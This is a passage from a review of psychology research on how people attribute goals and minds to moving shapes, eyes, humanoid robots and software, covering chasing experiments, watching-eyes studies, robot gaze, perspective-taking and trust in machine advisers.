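Psychologists have also studied which cues viewers use in such films. One is self-started movement. When a triangle and the door move together in Heider and Simmel's film, nothing at the point of contact shows which is pushing which, yet viewers always said that the triangle moved the door. Heider and Simmel explained this by the rest of the film, in which the triangle often moves alone and the door never does. They predicted that viewers would see the door push the triangle if only the door moved by itself elsewhere in the film.

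According to some researchers cited in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (2023), self-started movement alone is too ambiguous to distinguish living things from other things. A ball that starts rolling may be on a slope the viewer cannot see, and a clockwork toy starts moving by itself when wound up.

Changes in speed and direction can make a moving shape look alive. Tremoulet and Feldman (2000) showed people a single small shape that moved across an empty screen, then turned and changed speed. Viewers were more inclined to see it as alive when these changes were larger. Morales-Bader and colleagues note that such changes are enough to make an object look animate when nothing visible could have caused them. But an object can look alive without appearing to have a goal. A moth turns constantly, for example, and someone watching it may have no idea where it is trying to go.

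Viewers come closer to seeing a goal when a shape reacts to another from a distance, because the reaction connects its movement to something else. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* compares two scenes. In one, a red circle hits a green circle and the green one moves off, like a billiard ball. In the other, the green circle moves away before the red one reaches it. The scenes look almost the same, but in the second the red circle seems to want to catch the green one, which seems to want to escape. The disc that dodges from corner to corner in Heider and Simmel's film has the same effect.

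According to *The social brain*, people easily attribute intentions even to a shapeless object if it seems to move in response to what they do or say. Such responsiveness is the cue most relevant to chatbots and other programs that answer their users, but it may work differently for people who only watch the exchange. Beier and Carey (2013) had adults and infants of 12 to 13 months watch a faceless object respond to an experimenter. They measured whether the infants later followed the direction in which the object seemed to be attending, and whether the adults described it in psychological terms. Well-timed responses were not enough for either group, because it also mattered whether the experimenter was behaving as people do with a social partner.

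### Chases that have a right answer

In most of these experiments, nobody can check whether the viewers are right, because a cardboard triangle has no goal. In experiments on chasing, however, a computer program moves the shapes, and the researchers know whether it has made one pursue another. They can therefore compare what people see with what the shape is doing, as the claim about software and humanoids requires.

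Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009) called the pursuing shape a wolf and its target a sheep. They varied how far the wolf's heading could stray from a straight line to the sheep, a quantity they called chasing subtlety. At 0 degrees, the wolf always heads straight for the sheep. At 90 degrees, it can head up to 90 degrees to either side of the sheep, so it still gets closer over time but by a less direct route. Above 90 degrees, it sometimes moves away.

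In one task, people searched several moving discs for a chase, in which one disc (the "wolf") pursued another (the "sheep"). In another, they steered the sheep themselves and tried not to let the wolf catch it. They readily saw the chase when the wolf headed almost straight for the sheep. When the wolf strayed further from that path, it could keep closing in without people noticing that it was the wolf, even though they were looking for it. The researchers compared this to stalking.

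*Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception* (Varrier, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports an online repeat of the basic comparison with 312 people and only two dots, one black and one grey. The researchers converted subtlety to directness, calculated as (180 − subtlety) / 180. A wolf that never strays scores 1, and one that may stray by 90 degrees scores 0.5. After each six-second clip, participants placed a marker between "moving independently" (0) and "chasing" (1) and said which dot was chasing.

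As directness rose from its lowest to its highest value, ratings rose by about 0.8, and participants became better at picking out the wolf. Part of the effect came from distance, since a wolf that moves more directly stays closer to its sheep. With average distance held constant, ratings still rose by about 0.6. The ratings followed an S-shaped curve, so changes in directness made the most difference in the middle of the range.

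People differed in how much evidence they needed to see a chase. Some saw pursuit almost everywhere and others only when it was blatant, but average results don't show this difference. Eleven of the 312 participants leaned towards "chasing" even for the least direct clips, and individual patterns were fairly stable when 240 participants returned about two months later. Dartmouth's *Socialness Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2022) reports similar disagreement about which animations show a social interaction.

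People can also see a chase where there is none. In a later study with Gregory McCarthy, Gao and Scholl (2010) showed people dart-shaped figures that moved at random but kept turning to point at a disc. Viewers saw the darts as hunting the disc, although none was following it. The researchers called this the wolfpack effect. When participants controlled the disc, they kept away from darts that pointed at it more than from darts turned at right angles to it. The same mistake could be sensible for an animal that might be killed if it missed a predator.

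The two studies show that people make errors in both directions when they judge faceless shapes. They missed a shape that was pursuing a target because its route was untidy, and they saw pursuit in harmless shapes because of the way the shapes pointed. In both cases, people relied on a cue that usually accompanies pursuit, but here one appeared without the other.

Varrier and colleagues also tested what makes an interaction look hostile. Two dots wandered around, charged at each other, touched and went back to wandering. Both dots followed the same instructions in every clip except for the speed of the charge, which ranged from 1.5 to 9 pixels per frame. The faster the charge, the more the 319 participants rated the dots as fighting rather than playing, so speed alone can make a faceless shape look more aggressive. The researchers had told the participants that the dots stood for children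 in a park, which probably made the ratings more playful overall. In a pilot without this story, 103 people described the clips in their own words, and their descriptions also shifted toward fighting as the charge got faster.

Noticing a chase takes effort rather than happening automatically. In *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, people searched for a chase among other moving objects, and each added object slowed them about twice as much as it did when they searched for objects of the same colour. A chase does not stand out among other moving objects the way a red dot does among green ones. Someone who is not looking for a chase may overlook even a fairly direct one.

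### Efficient routes and groups

Experiments with infants reduce the worry that adults learned to treat shapes as characters from the thousands of cartoons they have seen. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues (1995) showed 12-month-olds a small circle that repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier. The new clips showed the small circle either making the same jump over nothing or going straight to the large circle.

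Infants usually look longer at things that surprise them. These infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at the new straight path, which should have surprised them more if they had learned only how the circle moved. A second group, which had seen the circle make the same jumps when the barrier was not in its way, did not respond like this. The first group seems to have understood the jump as a way of getting to the large circle, and to have expected a shorter route once one was available. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* cites such work as evidence that infants expect dots to pursue goals as an intentional actor would.

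Gergely and Csibra themselves make the more modest claim that the infants take a teleological stance, which explains an action by its outcome and the obstacles in the way. An infant who takes this stance need not think the circle has beliefs or desires. Datteri's proposed test for robots would adapt an experiment of this kind.

Some actions have no obvious outcome by which to judge their efficiency. Schachner and Carey (2013) give the example of an agent that slides right and left, jumps up and down once and slides back, as a person might in a dance or ritual. Observers who can find no outside effect that would explain such movements tend to conclude that the movements themselves are the goal. Someone watching a humanoid robot dance on a stage could reason the same way. They would be attributing a narrow goal to the robot, which would not mean they expect it to pursue anything after the dance.

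People also attribute goals to groups of objects. Bloom and Veres (1999) remade Heider and Simmel's film with a group of small shapes in place of each character. In the version that most encouraged people to see intentions, viewers described the groups as purposeful to the same extent as single shapes. The researchers also included groups that did not move in a structured way, to check that a cluster of shapes was not enough by itself to suggest a purpose. The tendency to see goals in groups matters for software because many systems have no single part that a user could identify as the agent. It also fits the way people talk about companies and countries, though a viewer can see five squares chase a disc without thinking that the squares share a mind.

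### From shapes to software

These experiments show that people can see goals in things without a face or body. Adults do it with cardboard shapes, and infants seem to do it with circles. If people do attribute too few goals to software, something other than its lack of a face or body must be responsible.

One possible explanation is that software usually hides its behaviour. Heider and Simmel's viewers saw the large triangle, the disc, the walls between them and every step of the pursuit. The infants could tell that a jump was unnecessary only because they could see that the barrier had gone. A trading program's customer may see only a changing balance, not the trades the program considered, the limits it ran into or the ways it got around them. Without this information, even a perfectly rational observer would find it hard to tell a program that pursues profit from one that follows a fixed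 schedule of purchases in a rising market.

Some programs' behaviour is much less hidden. A chess program makes all its moves on the board, and a coding agent may list each file it opens and each test it runs. If hidden behaviour is the main obstacle, people should attribute goals to these programs fairly readily. They may still do so less readily than with shapes, because a list of commands lacks the turns, dodges and approaches that viewers respond to in the films. Viewers can watch the disc go around an obstacle, but a reader has to work out from the list that the agent did so.

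In the stalking experiment, people overlooked a wolf that took an untidy route even when they could see its every movement, which suggests that full visibility might not be enough either. People might just as easily overlook a program that pursues an outcome through many small steps, some of which temporarily lead away from it. This is an analogy, and a user with time to study a record of the steps has advantages over someone watching discs on a screen for a few seconds. A direct test would keep a program's behaviour the same and vary how much of it people can see. One group would see only the result, another would read the list of steps, and a third would watch the steps as an animation. If people overlook the program's goals because it has no face, all three groups should attribute few goals to it. If they overlook them because its behaviour is hidden, the first group should attribute the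 fewest.

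## Experiments with eyes and faces

Unlike the moving, eyeless shapes in those films, a picture of eyes looks like part of a living thing but does nothing. Psychologists first used such pictures to test whether eyes make people behave as if someone were watching. More recently, they have compared robots with and without eyes to see whether people attribute more of a mind to those that have them.

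### Pictures of watching eyes

In a dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. In *Nobody's watching?*, Haley and Fessler (2005) had people play anonymously on computers, some of which displayed a pair of stylized eyes. Almost twice as many participants gave money when the screen displayed eyes.

Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006), in *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, then tested pictures of eyes in a university coffee room where people paid for their drinks using an honesty box. They stuck photocopied pictures of either eyes or flowers on the wall. People paid substantially more when the picture was of eyes, as Nettle (2022) recalls in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, eyes that looked straight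 at the observer worked best.

The usual explanation is that people behave better when others can see them, and that eyes trigger this habit even in someone who knows that nobody is there. In *The watching eyes effect in the Dictator Game*, Nettle, Harper and colleagues (2013) infer from Haley and Fessler's result that people detect gaze automatically, and that even a crude likeness of eyes can trigger this response. According to *"Watching Eyes" Triggers Third-Party Punishment*, other researchers have used a picture of a robot's eyes, or just three dots arranged like a face. If the effect is real, eyes on a robot might change how people behave around it, whatever they believe about the machine.

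Many later studies failed to find the effect. In *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) registered their predictions in advance and had 355 students decide how to split $10 with another participant. Some students saw eyes on the screen just before deciding, and others saw a blank background. A third group knew that a board would show everyone's decisions afterwards. The eyes made no significant difference to how much students gave or to whether they reported feeling watched. On a seven-point scale, agreement that someone was watching the amount they gave averaged 2.39 with eyes and 2.74 without. However, the students answered this question several minutes after seeing the eyes, so any feeling of being watched might have faded.

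This was a weaker test than its size suggests. Students whose decisions would go on the board felt more watched (3.64) but gave no more than the others. More than half of the students split the money equally, which left little room for giving to increase. A picture of eyes was unlikely to increase giving in this game when a real audience did not.

Other failures came from different settings. Raihani and Bshary (2012), in *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images*, ran a large online dictator game in which people gave more when they saw flowers than when they saw eyes. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* (2016) reports no effect on gifts to charity. Northover, Pedersen and colleagues found no effect on moral judgements in four experiments.

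The same group also ran two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, on whether eyes and similar cues increase generosity. Northover describes them in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. One covered how much money people gave, with 2,732 participants in 26 experiments. The other covered how many people gave anything at all, with 19,512 participants in 27 experiments. Neither found a significant effect. Northover also points out that individual studies often found an effect only under some condition, and that the condition differed between studies. In one study the eyes affected men but not women, in another they worked only when few people were around, and in a third only when many were.

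Nettle replies that these failures have little to do with the coffee room. People who know they are in an experiment already feel watched, and they tend to be generous anyway. In the coffee room, people did not know about the experiment, few others were around to see them, and few paid unprompted. The meta-analyses left out studies like this. Nettle also cites later field studies with positive results, including a campaign against dog fouling by the charity Keep Britain Tidy. *Images of Eyes Enhance Investments in a Real-Life Public Good* (Francey and Bergmüller, 2012) found that people spent about twice as long clearing up litter when pictures of eyes were nearby.

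This defence has some force, but the field evidence is less solid than Nettle suggests. Jenner (2022) re-examined the Keep Britain Tidy trial in a doctoral thesis and accepted that bad behaviour fell sharply, but could not establish that the eyes were the reason. Nettle also wrote that he knew of no direct replication of the coffee room experiment, but Carbon and Hesslinger (2011) had attempted one in *Cues-of-Being-Watched Paradigm Revisited*. They also reanalysed the original data, and their findings did not clearly support the original result.

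Eyes may be better at discouraging bad behaviour than at encouraging good behaviour. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) combined 15 experiments with a total of 2,035 participants and found that eyes reduced the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35%. If 20 out of 100 people would otherwise drop litter, that reduction would leave 13.

*How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a larger and more recent analysis, collected 216 results from 91 articles on all kinds of behaviour and found a much weaker effect. The average effect was small but statistically significant. If half of a group would do something without the eyes, an effect of this size would raise the proportion to about 56%. Neither the type of behaviour nor the type of experiment made a significant difference, which counts somewhat against both Nettle's distinction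 and the idea that eyes mainly prevent bad behaviour.

Pictures of eyes probably have a small effect on average, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will appear. The effect is too weak to support the idea that people cannot help responding to eyes as if somebody were there.

Even a large effect would not show that anyone attributed a mind to the picture. Someone who pays for coffee under a photocopy of eyes presumably knows that the picture cannot see them. The eyes may just remind them that a colleague could walk in, or that people are supposed to pay.

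Researchers have tested two other explanations, neither of which involves attributing a mind to a picture. One is that eyes make people less impulsive. Shinohara and Yamamoto (2018), in *No Evidence for the Watching-Eyes Effect on Human Impulsivity*, found that students choosing between a small sum now and a larger one later were no more patient in front of a face than in front of flowers. The other is that eyes make animals in general more cautious. Neilands, Hassall and colleagues (2020), in *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food*, had owners forbid their dogs to take some food and then turn their backs, with a photograph above the food. The dogs held out about as long under a photograph of eyes as under one of flowers. Both results fit the view that people who respond to eyes are protecting their reputation. On this view, they care what other people might think of them and need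 not attribute thoughts or goals to the picture.

### Robots with and without eyes

A more direct way to test whether eyes lead people to see a mind is to ask them about the thing that has the eyes. Hietanen, Linnunsalo and Küster did this with humanoid robots in *The impact of eyes on attributions of agency and experience in humanoid robots* (2026). They used an AI image generator to make 48 realistic full-body pictures (Dolan, *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind*, 2026). The pictures showed 24 robots, each once with eyes and once with the eyes digitally removed. The robots had either adult or childlike proportions, and either a sculpted face or a display screen.

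Each of 200 adults looked at 24 of the pictures and answered four questions about each on a scale from one to nine. Heise online's *People are more likely to attribute consciousness to robots with eyes* reports that the questions covered self-control, acting with deliberation, telling right from wrong, feeling emotions, and having a personality and consciousness. Participants gave robots with eyes higher ratings for both agency and experience. Eyes made more difference for childlike robots than for adult-looking ones. Robots with screens for faces scored slightly higher than those with sculpted faces, perhaps because people associate screens with advanced computers.

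In a second experiment, 100 other adults took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how closely people associate two categories. Of these, 51 sorted words about agency, such as "planful" and "mindless", and 49 sorted words about experience, such as "sensitive" and "unfeeling". Both groups associated these capacities more strongly with robots that had eyes than with robots that did not. Among people with a strong interest in new technology, the lack of eyes weakened the association with experience even more. The researchers suggest that enthusiasts expect modern robots to have some feelings, and that a blank face conflicts with this expectation.

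Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025) describes the second result as a sign that eyes affect mind perception at an early, preconscious stage. The test can't establish this, because films could have created the association without making anyone believe that these robots can plan. The second experiment makes it less likely that participants in the first were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

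The ratings are good evidence that eyes change how people judge a humanoid, because the two versions of each robot were otherwise the same. They are weaker evidence that people overrate robots with eyes, because eyes are a fair clue to ability if manufacturers tend to put them on their more capable machines. Participants may also have underrated the eyeless robots, since erasing the eyes could have made the faces look unfinished. Linnunsalo told Dolan that surprisingly many new humanoids have no eyes, so people may attribute less to them than to the robots in older studies.

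Two other studies suggest that how human a robot's features are affects how much mind people see in it. *Robots with Display Screens* reports that people saw more mind in a robot when its screen showed a more humanlike face. In *Seeing Minds in Others*, which used a series of images running from machine to human, people attributed no more mind to humanoid robots than to mechanical ones. Ratings rose only when the images included human features. If this is right, a head, two arms and two legs add little by themselves, and much of the mind people see in a humanoid robot may come from its face.

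The main weakness of the study by Hietanen and colleagues is that it used still pictures, so the robots did not move, speak or look at anyone. A real robot's behaviour might outweigh the effect of its eyes, or might strengthen it if the eyes followed people around a room. The participants were also all from Western, English-speaking countries.

### Eye contact with a robot

Research on human gaze gives reason to doubt that still pictures are enough. People's skin, facial muscles and heart rate respond differently when a live person looks straight at them than when that person looks away. Several studies using pictures or videos of neutral faces did not find these differences. Linnunsalo, Küster and colleagues (2023), in *Psychophysiological responses to eye contact with a humanoid robot*, review this work and mention one likely reason, that people must feel that another mind is looking at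 them. In an earlier experiment, participants responded more to a live person's direct gaze only when they believed that the person could see them.

Linnunsalo and colleagues tested whether the same is true of a robot. They sat 68 people in front of a panel that could switch from opaque to transparent in three milliseconds. Behind it, a small humanoid robot called NAO either faced the participant or had its head turned 65 degrees to the side. Before the trials, the experimenters introduced NAO to one group by name, as an autonomous robot that could interact socially. They told the other group that "the robot" was remote-controlled and could not move on its own. During the trials, both groups saw the robot only facing them or with its head turned away.

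The researchers expected direct gaze to have an effect only in the group that thought NAO was autonomous. But in both groups, direct gaze produced a larger N170, a brain response to faces that peaks within about 170 milliseconds, and more activity in the cheek muscle that people use to smile. As predicted, direct gaze increased the frontal P300 only in people who thought the robot was autonomous. This brain response comes 300 to 400 milliseconds after people see something and reflects attention to things that matter to them.

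People seem to respond to a robot's gaze partly because of how the robot looks and partly because of what they believe about it. Neither response shows that participants attributed a goal to NAO, since someone can feel that a robot is looking at them without inferring that it has a goal. But the same gaze from the same robot affected people differently when they had met it as an autonomous machine. The researchers attribute this to the robot's seemingly autonomous social behaviour, so the experimenters' description of the robot may not fully explain the difference. Another experiment they cite is clearer evidence that beliefs matter, because people responded less to NAO's gaze when they believed the robot could not see them.

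Eyes might also make a robot easier to work with, because people use each other's gaze to predict each other's actions. Some manufacturers have added eyes to industrial robots for similar reasons. Pilacinski, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *The robot eyes don't have it*, tested the idea in virtual reality with Baxter, a two-armed robot with a screen for a head. Baxter handed tools across a table to 38 people. In half the trials the screen displayed eyes that followed the robot's moving hand, and in the other half the screen was off.

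Participants trusted Baxter slightly more when it had eyes, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, but they took longer to complete the handover task. Their pupils were also smaller, which the researchers take as another sign that working with the eyes was less comfortable. Pupil size is weaker evidence than the slower handovers, because pupils shrink in bright light and a screen that is on may be brighter than one that is off. The researchers suggest that eyes may distract people. They also cite a study with a real one-armed robot, in which animated eyes improved neither people's performance nor their impression of the robot.

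These results are compatible with the finding that people see more mind in robots with eyes. Pilacinski and colleagues asked about trust, including whether the robot seemed competent and well-meaning, but not about whether it seemed able to plan or feel. People handing tools back and forth with Baxter can also see what it does, so its eyes add less information than eyes do in a photograph of an unknown robot.

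### Seeing things from a robot's side

Researchers also measure whether people take account of what a robot would see. Psychologists call this visual perspective-taking. It can mean working out whether someone else can see an object, or how the object looks from where they are.

One task uses a number on a table that reads as 9 from the participant's side and 6 from the opposite side. Participants answer more slowly and are more likely to say "6" when somebody sits opposite them, even though that person has no part in the task. In another task, participants count the dots on the walls of a pictured room. They do worse when a figure in the room faces a wall with a different number of dots. *Good to see you R2-D2* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes both tasks and the disagreement over whether machines affect people in the same way.

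In seven experiments, Zhao and Malle (2022) found that people spontaneously took a robot's perspective when it performed goal-directed actions, just as they do with humans. They did so more when the robot looked highly humanlike, and not at all when the agent had no human appearance. The effect persisted when people found a humanlike agent eerie, which rules out an "uncanny valley" (the idea that robots unsettle people when they look almost but not quite human). It also persisted when the agent obviously had no mind.

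Zhao and Malle call their explanation the mere-appearance hypothesis. People learn to take the perspective of other humans, and they extend the habit to anything that looks similar enough. On this view, perspective-taking doesn't depend on seeing a mind in the thing. A person could work out what a shop mannequin would see if it could see, while being certain that it sees nothing.

If that is right, a robot's human shape can change people's behavior without changing their beliefs, and studies of perspective-taking cannot show that people attribute too many goals to humanoid robots.

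Some machines that do not look human also lead people to take their perspective, contrary to what the hypothesis implies. Wahn and Berio (2023), in *The influence of robot appearance on visual perspective taking*, found this effect for a camera in four experiments, but not for features resembling those of non-human animals. They suggest that a camera has the effect because it implies that somebody may be watching through it. Animals can see, but nobody watches through them, which would explain why the animal features did not have the effect. If so, people who take a camera's perspective may be thinking about its user, and need not attribute anything to the camera.

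Hu and colleagues propose that actions matter more than appearance. They tested this with a black circle that looked nothing like a person. In one version it had an eye whose pupil moved towards a target, in another it had tentacles that could reach for the target, and in a third it had both. The circle was at the left or right of the screen, turned sideways, and the targets were blue squares that appeared above or below the centre. Each square was therefore to the left or right from the circle's position, but not from the participants'. The researchers told participants to ignore the circle and press a left or right key depending on whether the square was light or dark blue.

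When the circle could both look and reach, participants responded faster if the square was on the same side of the circle as the key they had to press, averaging 493 milliseconds compared with 498 when the sides did not match. An eye alone or tentacles alone had no such effect. In a later experiment, the effect persisted when the circle looked before it reached, but not when it reached first. Hu and colleagues conclude that the action has to appear to result from what the agent has seen. They obtained similar results with more mechanical-looking figures and with the dot-counting task.

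Five milliseconds is a tiny difference. The first experiment had 36 participants, though each completed 960 trials, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. Earlier work with a Lego robot suggests a less social explanation: people may use any conspicuous object nearby as a reference point for left and right. The order effect is hard to explain this way, because the circle is equally conspicuous whichever action comes first. Hu and colleagues also included the dot-counting experiment partly to rule out other explanations.

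A human appearance therefore does not seem to be necessary for perspective-taking, and it may not be sufficient. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which people did not take the perspective of a human-shaped figure whose head was all one colour, so that nobody could tell where it was looking. The mere-appearance hypothesis could still be true in a weaker form, in which a human shape is one of several things that prompt people to consider another viewpoint. Most of the agents that prompted perspective-taking had eyes or a lens that appeared to look, but the circle with only an eye had no effect, and neither did the animal features.

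People who take a machine's perspective can make practical mistakes even if they have no beliefs about its mind. A warehouse worker may assume that a humanoid robot has noticed them because its head is turned their way, although its working sensors may be in its chest. With a coding agent, users are more likely to overlook what it can access, since it has no head that turns towards the files it reads. The work of Hu and colleagues suggests that a program could make the agent's activity easier to follow by showing a marker moving to a file before the agent changes it, so that users would see it look and then act.

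## Experiments that give the same behaviour to different bodies

A humanoid robot and a trading program differ in both behaviour and appearance, so if people attribute more goals to the robot, they may be responding to either. Researchers can separate these effects by giving several machines the same behaviour and changing only their appearance. If people still attribute different things to the machines, appearance is the cause, though this doesn't show which judgement is wrong. The pictures of robots with and without eyes also varied only appearance, but those robots did nothing. In the experiments below, machines play games, drive, give advice and offer people money.

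### Reading minds in random moves

Krach, Hegel and colleagues (2008), in *Can Machines Think?*, had 20 men play a game against four opponents: a computer, a pair of Lego arms that pressed keys, a humanoid robot and another man. The humanoid looked like a five-year-old child from the waist up and had a face that could move. Participants first met all four opponents at a table. They then lay in a brain scanner, where a picture showed which opponent they were about to play. Every opponent's moves were random, but none of the participants realised this.

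In each game, both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Participant cooperates | 20 points each | Participant 10, opponent 20 |
| Participant defects | Participant 20, opponent 10 | 0 points each |

The researchers call this game a prisoner's dilemma, but it isn't quite one, because a player never earns more points by defecting. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, cooperating earns an average of 15 points and defecting earns 10. The only reason to defect is to beat the opponent. A player who always defects finishes each game an average of five points ahead, and one who always cooperates finishes five behind. The researchers told participants both to win and to get a high score. Since no single choice achieved both, participants had a reason to think about what the opponent would do next.

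Activity in two brain regions linked to thinking about other minds, the right temporo-parietal junction and the medial frontal cortex, rose in the expected order: computer, Lego robot, humanoid, man. Participants' ratings of how intelligent the opponents were and how much fun they were to play against rose in the same order. Participants thought the humanoid played more competitively than the computer or the Lego robot, and about as competitively as the man. During the briefing, one participant insulted the humanoid and complained that it "always knows what I am playing".

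Despite the extra brain activity, participants cooperated in about 40% of games, whichever opponent they faced. This differs from the earlier finding that people cooperate less readily with a computer.

It is also unclear how much of the rise came from the humanoid's body. A trend across four opponents can come mainly from the two extremes, here the computer and the man. Krach and colleagues tested the trend and compared each opponent with a simple button-pressing task, but did not compare the two robots' brain results directly. Around the right temporo-parietal junction, the area more active than during the button-pressing task covered 664 voxels (small units of volume in a scan) for the computer, 1,123 for the Lego robot, 1,206 for the humanoid and 2,602 for the man. By this crude measure, the two robots seem to have had similar effects there. The difference between them was clearer in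 the frontal region, part of which passed the strictest statistical threshold only for the humanoid and the man.

The behaviour also differed slightly. During the briefing, the two robots and the man visibly pressed their keys, while nothing on the computer moved. The humanoid also turned towards whoever was playing. The differences in brain activity could therefore partly reflect movement and gaze. The sample was small and entirely male, with an average age of 24.5, so the results may not hold for other people. The researchers also assumed the order of human-likeness without checking it first. Participants later rated the humanoid as more human-like than the Lego robot, but they did not rate the computer or the man. The same brain regions are also active when people take someone else's perspective, and people may take a robot's perspective without thinking it has a mind.

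### Trust and blame

A name and a voice can also make a machine seem more human without changing what it does. Waytz, Heafner and Epley, in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features. A third had the same automated car, but it was called Iris, and a recorded female voice explained its features.

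Participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could feel its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. On a scale from 0 to 10, these ratings averaged 2.63 for the ordinary car, 5.86 for the nameless automated car and 7.30 for Iris. Automation therefore added 3.2 points, more than twice the 1.4 points added by the name and voice.

Towards the end of the drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. Waytz and colleagues measured participants' heart rates and had 42 students rate how startled the participants looked on video. Participants with Iris stayed calmer than those with the nameless automated car. They also blamed the car and its makers less for the crash, which was clearly the other driver's fault.

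But when the researchers asked participants how much they trusted the car, their answers did not differ significantly between the two automated versions. The evidence for an effect on trust therefore comes largely from physical reactions, and a familiar voice might keep people calm without convincing them that the car drives well. General Motors, which has an interest in how people respond to automated cars, paid for part of the research.

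In this experiment, trust meant confidence that the car would do its job. Waytz and colleagues point out that by the same logic, a robot built to kill should seem more lethal if people think it can plan. Seeing a mind in a machine could therefore make it seem more reassuring or more frightening, depending on its purpose.

The experiment with Iris could not show whether a human shape has the same effect as a voice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) varied the two separately in a simulation of drone warfare, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images flash past, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then returned without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could then change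 it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

In the second of two experiments, 423 people did this online with one of three advisers. The first was an animated humanoid that talked and gestured. The second was a camera-equipped machine that did not look human but spoke the same lines. The third looked the same as the second and introduced the task aloud, but gave its advice only as text.

When the adviser disagreed, participants changed their answer in 67.9% of cases with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the machine that used text. Speech seems to have made the advice slightly more persuasive, but the human shape did not add to this effect. The evidence that either speech or human shape mattered was weaker for decisions to fire.

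These results concern trust in the adviser's judgement rather than goals. On average, participants rated the adviser as better at the task than themselves (3.78 compared with 2.85 on a five-point scale), which is usually a good reason to defer to it, whether or not it wants anything. The machine without a human shape used only text, yet it still changed people's answers in almost two thirds of disagreements. If people underrate such machines, it isn't because they dismiss the machines' abilities. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a human shape may matter more in social tasks, such as judging someone's intentions, than in recognising images.

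Robots' appearance also affects moral judgements about them. In *Inevitable Psychological Mechanisms Triggered by Robot Appearance*, Malle and Scheutz (2016) report that one pattern in these judgements reversed when people looked at a humanoid robot instead of a mechanical one.

In a later study from the University of Helsinki, participants read about an agent facing a version of the trolley problem, in which it had to decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The agent was a human, an ordinary-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a more human-looking humanoid called iClooney. According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*, people judged the same decisions less ethically sound when a humanoid made them than when a human or an ordinary-looking robot did.

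The humanoids scored below both the ordinary robot and the human. If a human shape simply made people treat a robot more like a person, the humanoids should have scored between the two, so something else must have affected the judgement, perhaps unease about robots that look almost human. A low moral score also does not show that participants thought the robot had goals of its own, since they may have disapproved of whoever designed it to decide that way.

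### Suspecting a hidden motive

Suspicion is closer to goal attribution than trust is, because a person who suspects a trick usually assumes somebody wants something. Psychologists use the term "phantom costs" for the hidden risks and motives people imagine when an offer seems too generous. The research began with offers from humans. In one experiment, 39.4% of people accepted a cookie from a stranger, but only 20.5% did when the stranger also offered $2 to eat it. In another, people preferred a $205 flight to a $15 one because they imagined, for example, that the cheap airline's planes often crashed.

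According to the theory behind these experiments, phantom costs arise only when people expect others to look after their own interests, an offer goes against that expectation, and nobody has explained why. The first condition is doubtful for robots, because many people may think robots have no interests.

In *Too good to be true*, Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) repeated the cookie experiment with a man and with NAO, the small humanoid from the study of eye contact. Both used the same words, including the claim that they had cookies left over from a meal with friends, which is an odd thing for a robot to say. In the online version, 466 people saw a picture of either the man or NAO and rated whether there were hidden reasons for the offer. On a seven-point scale, adding $2 to the offer raised the average rating from 3.32 to 5.08 for the man and from 2.84 to 3.97 for NAO.

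People became suspicious of the robot too, but less so than of a man who made the same offer. *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (2025) suggests this may be because people who think a robot has no self-interest need no further explanation for its generosity.

NAO is only one robot, so Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, compared five, along with a human. They asked 664 people to imagine driving through a city when someone or something calls out and offers them a parking spot, in some cases with $10 for taking it. The picture showed one of the following:

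- Jibo, which scores about 1 out of 100 for human-likeness in a database of robots
- Sanbot, which scores 22
- NAO, which scores 46
- Romeo, which scores 62
- Geminoid, a robot built to look almost exactly like its creator, Hiroshi Ishiguro
- Ishiguro himself.

Participants suspected Ishiguro most (4.79 on a seven-point scale), followed by Geminoid (4.08). They suspected the other four robots less, with no significant differences among them. A more human shape therefore made no detectable difference until the robot could almost pass for a person. The $10 offer raised average suspicion from 3.10 to 4.55, with no sign that the increase differed between agents, so participants seem to have been suspicious of Geminoid whatever it offered.

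When participants explained the offer in their own words, they mentioned intentions, desires or beliefs less often for the robots than for Ishiguro, but about equally often for all five robots. They mentioned these more often when a robot offered the $10. Strange behaviour thus led people to look for a motive, as the theory of minds as explanations predicts. The similar results across the robots are evidence against the idea that a humanoid body by itself makes people attribute more goals to a machine. But even Jibo called out to the driver and pointed out the parking spot, which may have been enough to make it seem like an agent. The study did not include a faceless program, such as a parking app, whose $10 offer might look like an ordinary promotion.

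Lebrun and colleagues found that people were less suspicious of agents they anthropomorphised more, the opposite of what the team had predicted. However, their anthropomorphism scale makes this hard to interpret. An agent's score rises if people find it trustworthy and falls if they find it creepy, so a person who suspects a trick will tend to give it a low score. Geminoid, the most human-looking robot, had the lowest overall score of all six agents. The result may therefore mostly reflect people being less suspicious of agents they like.

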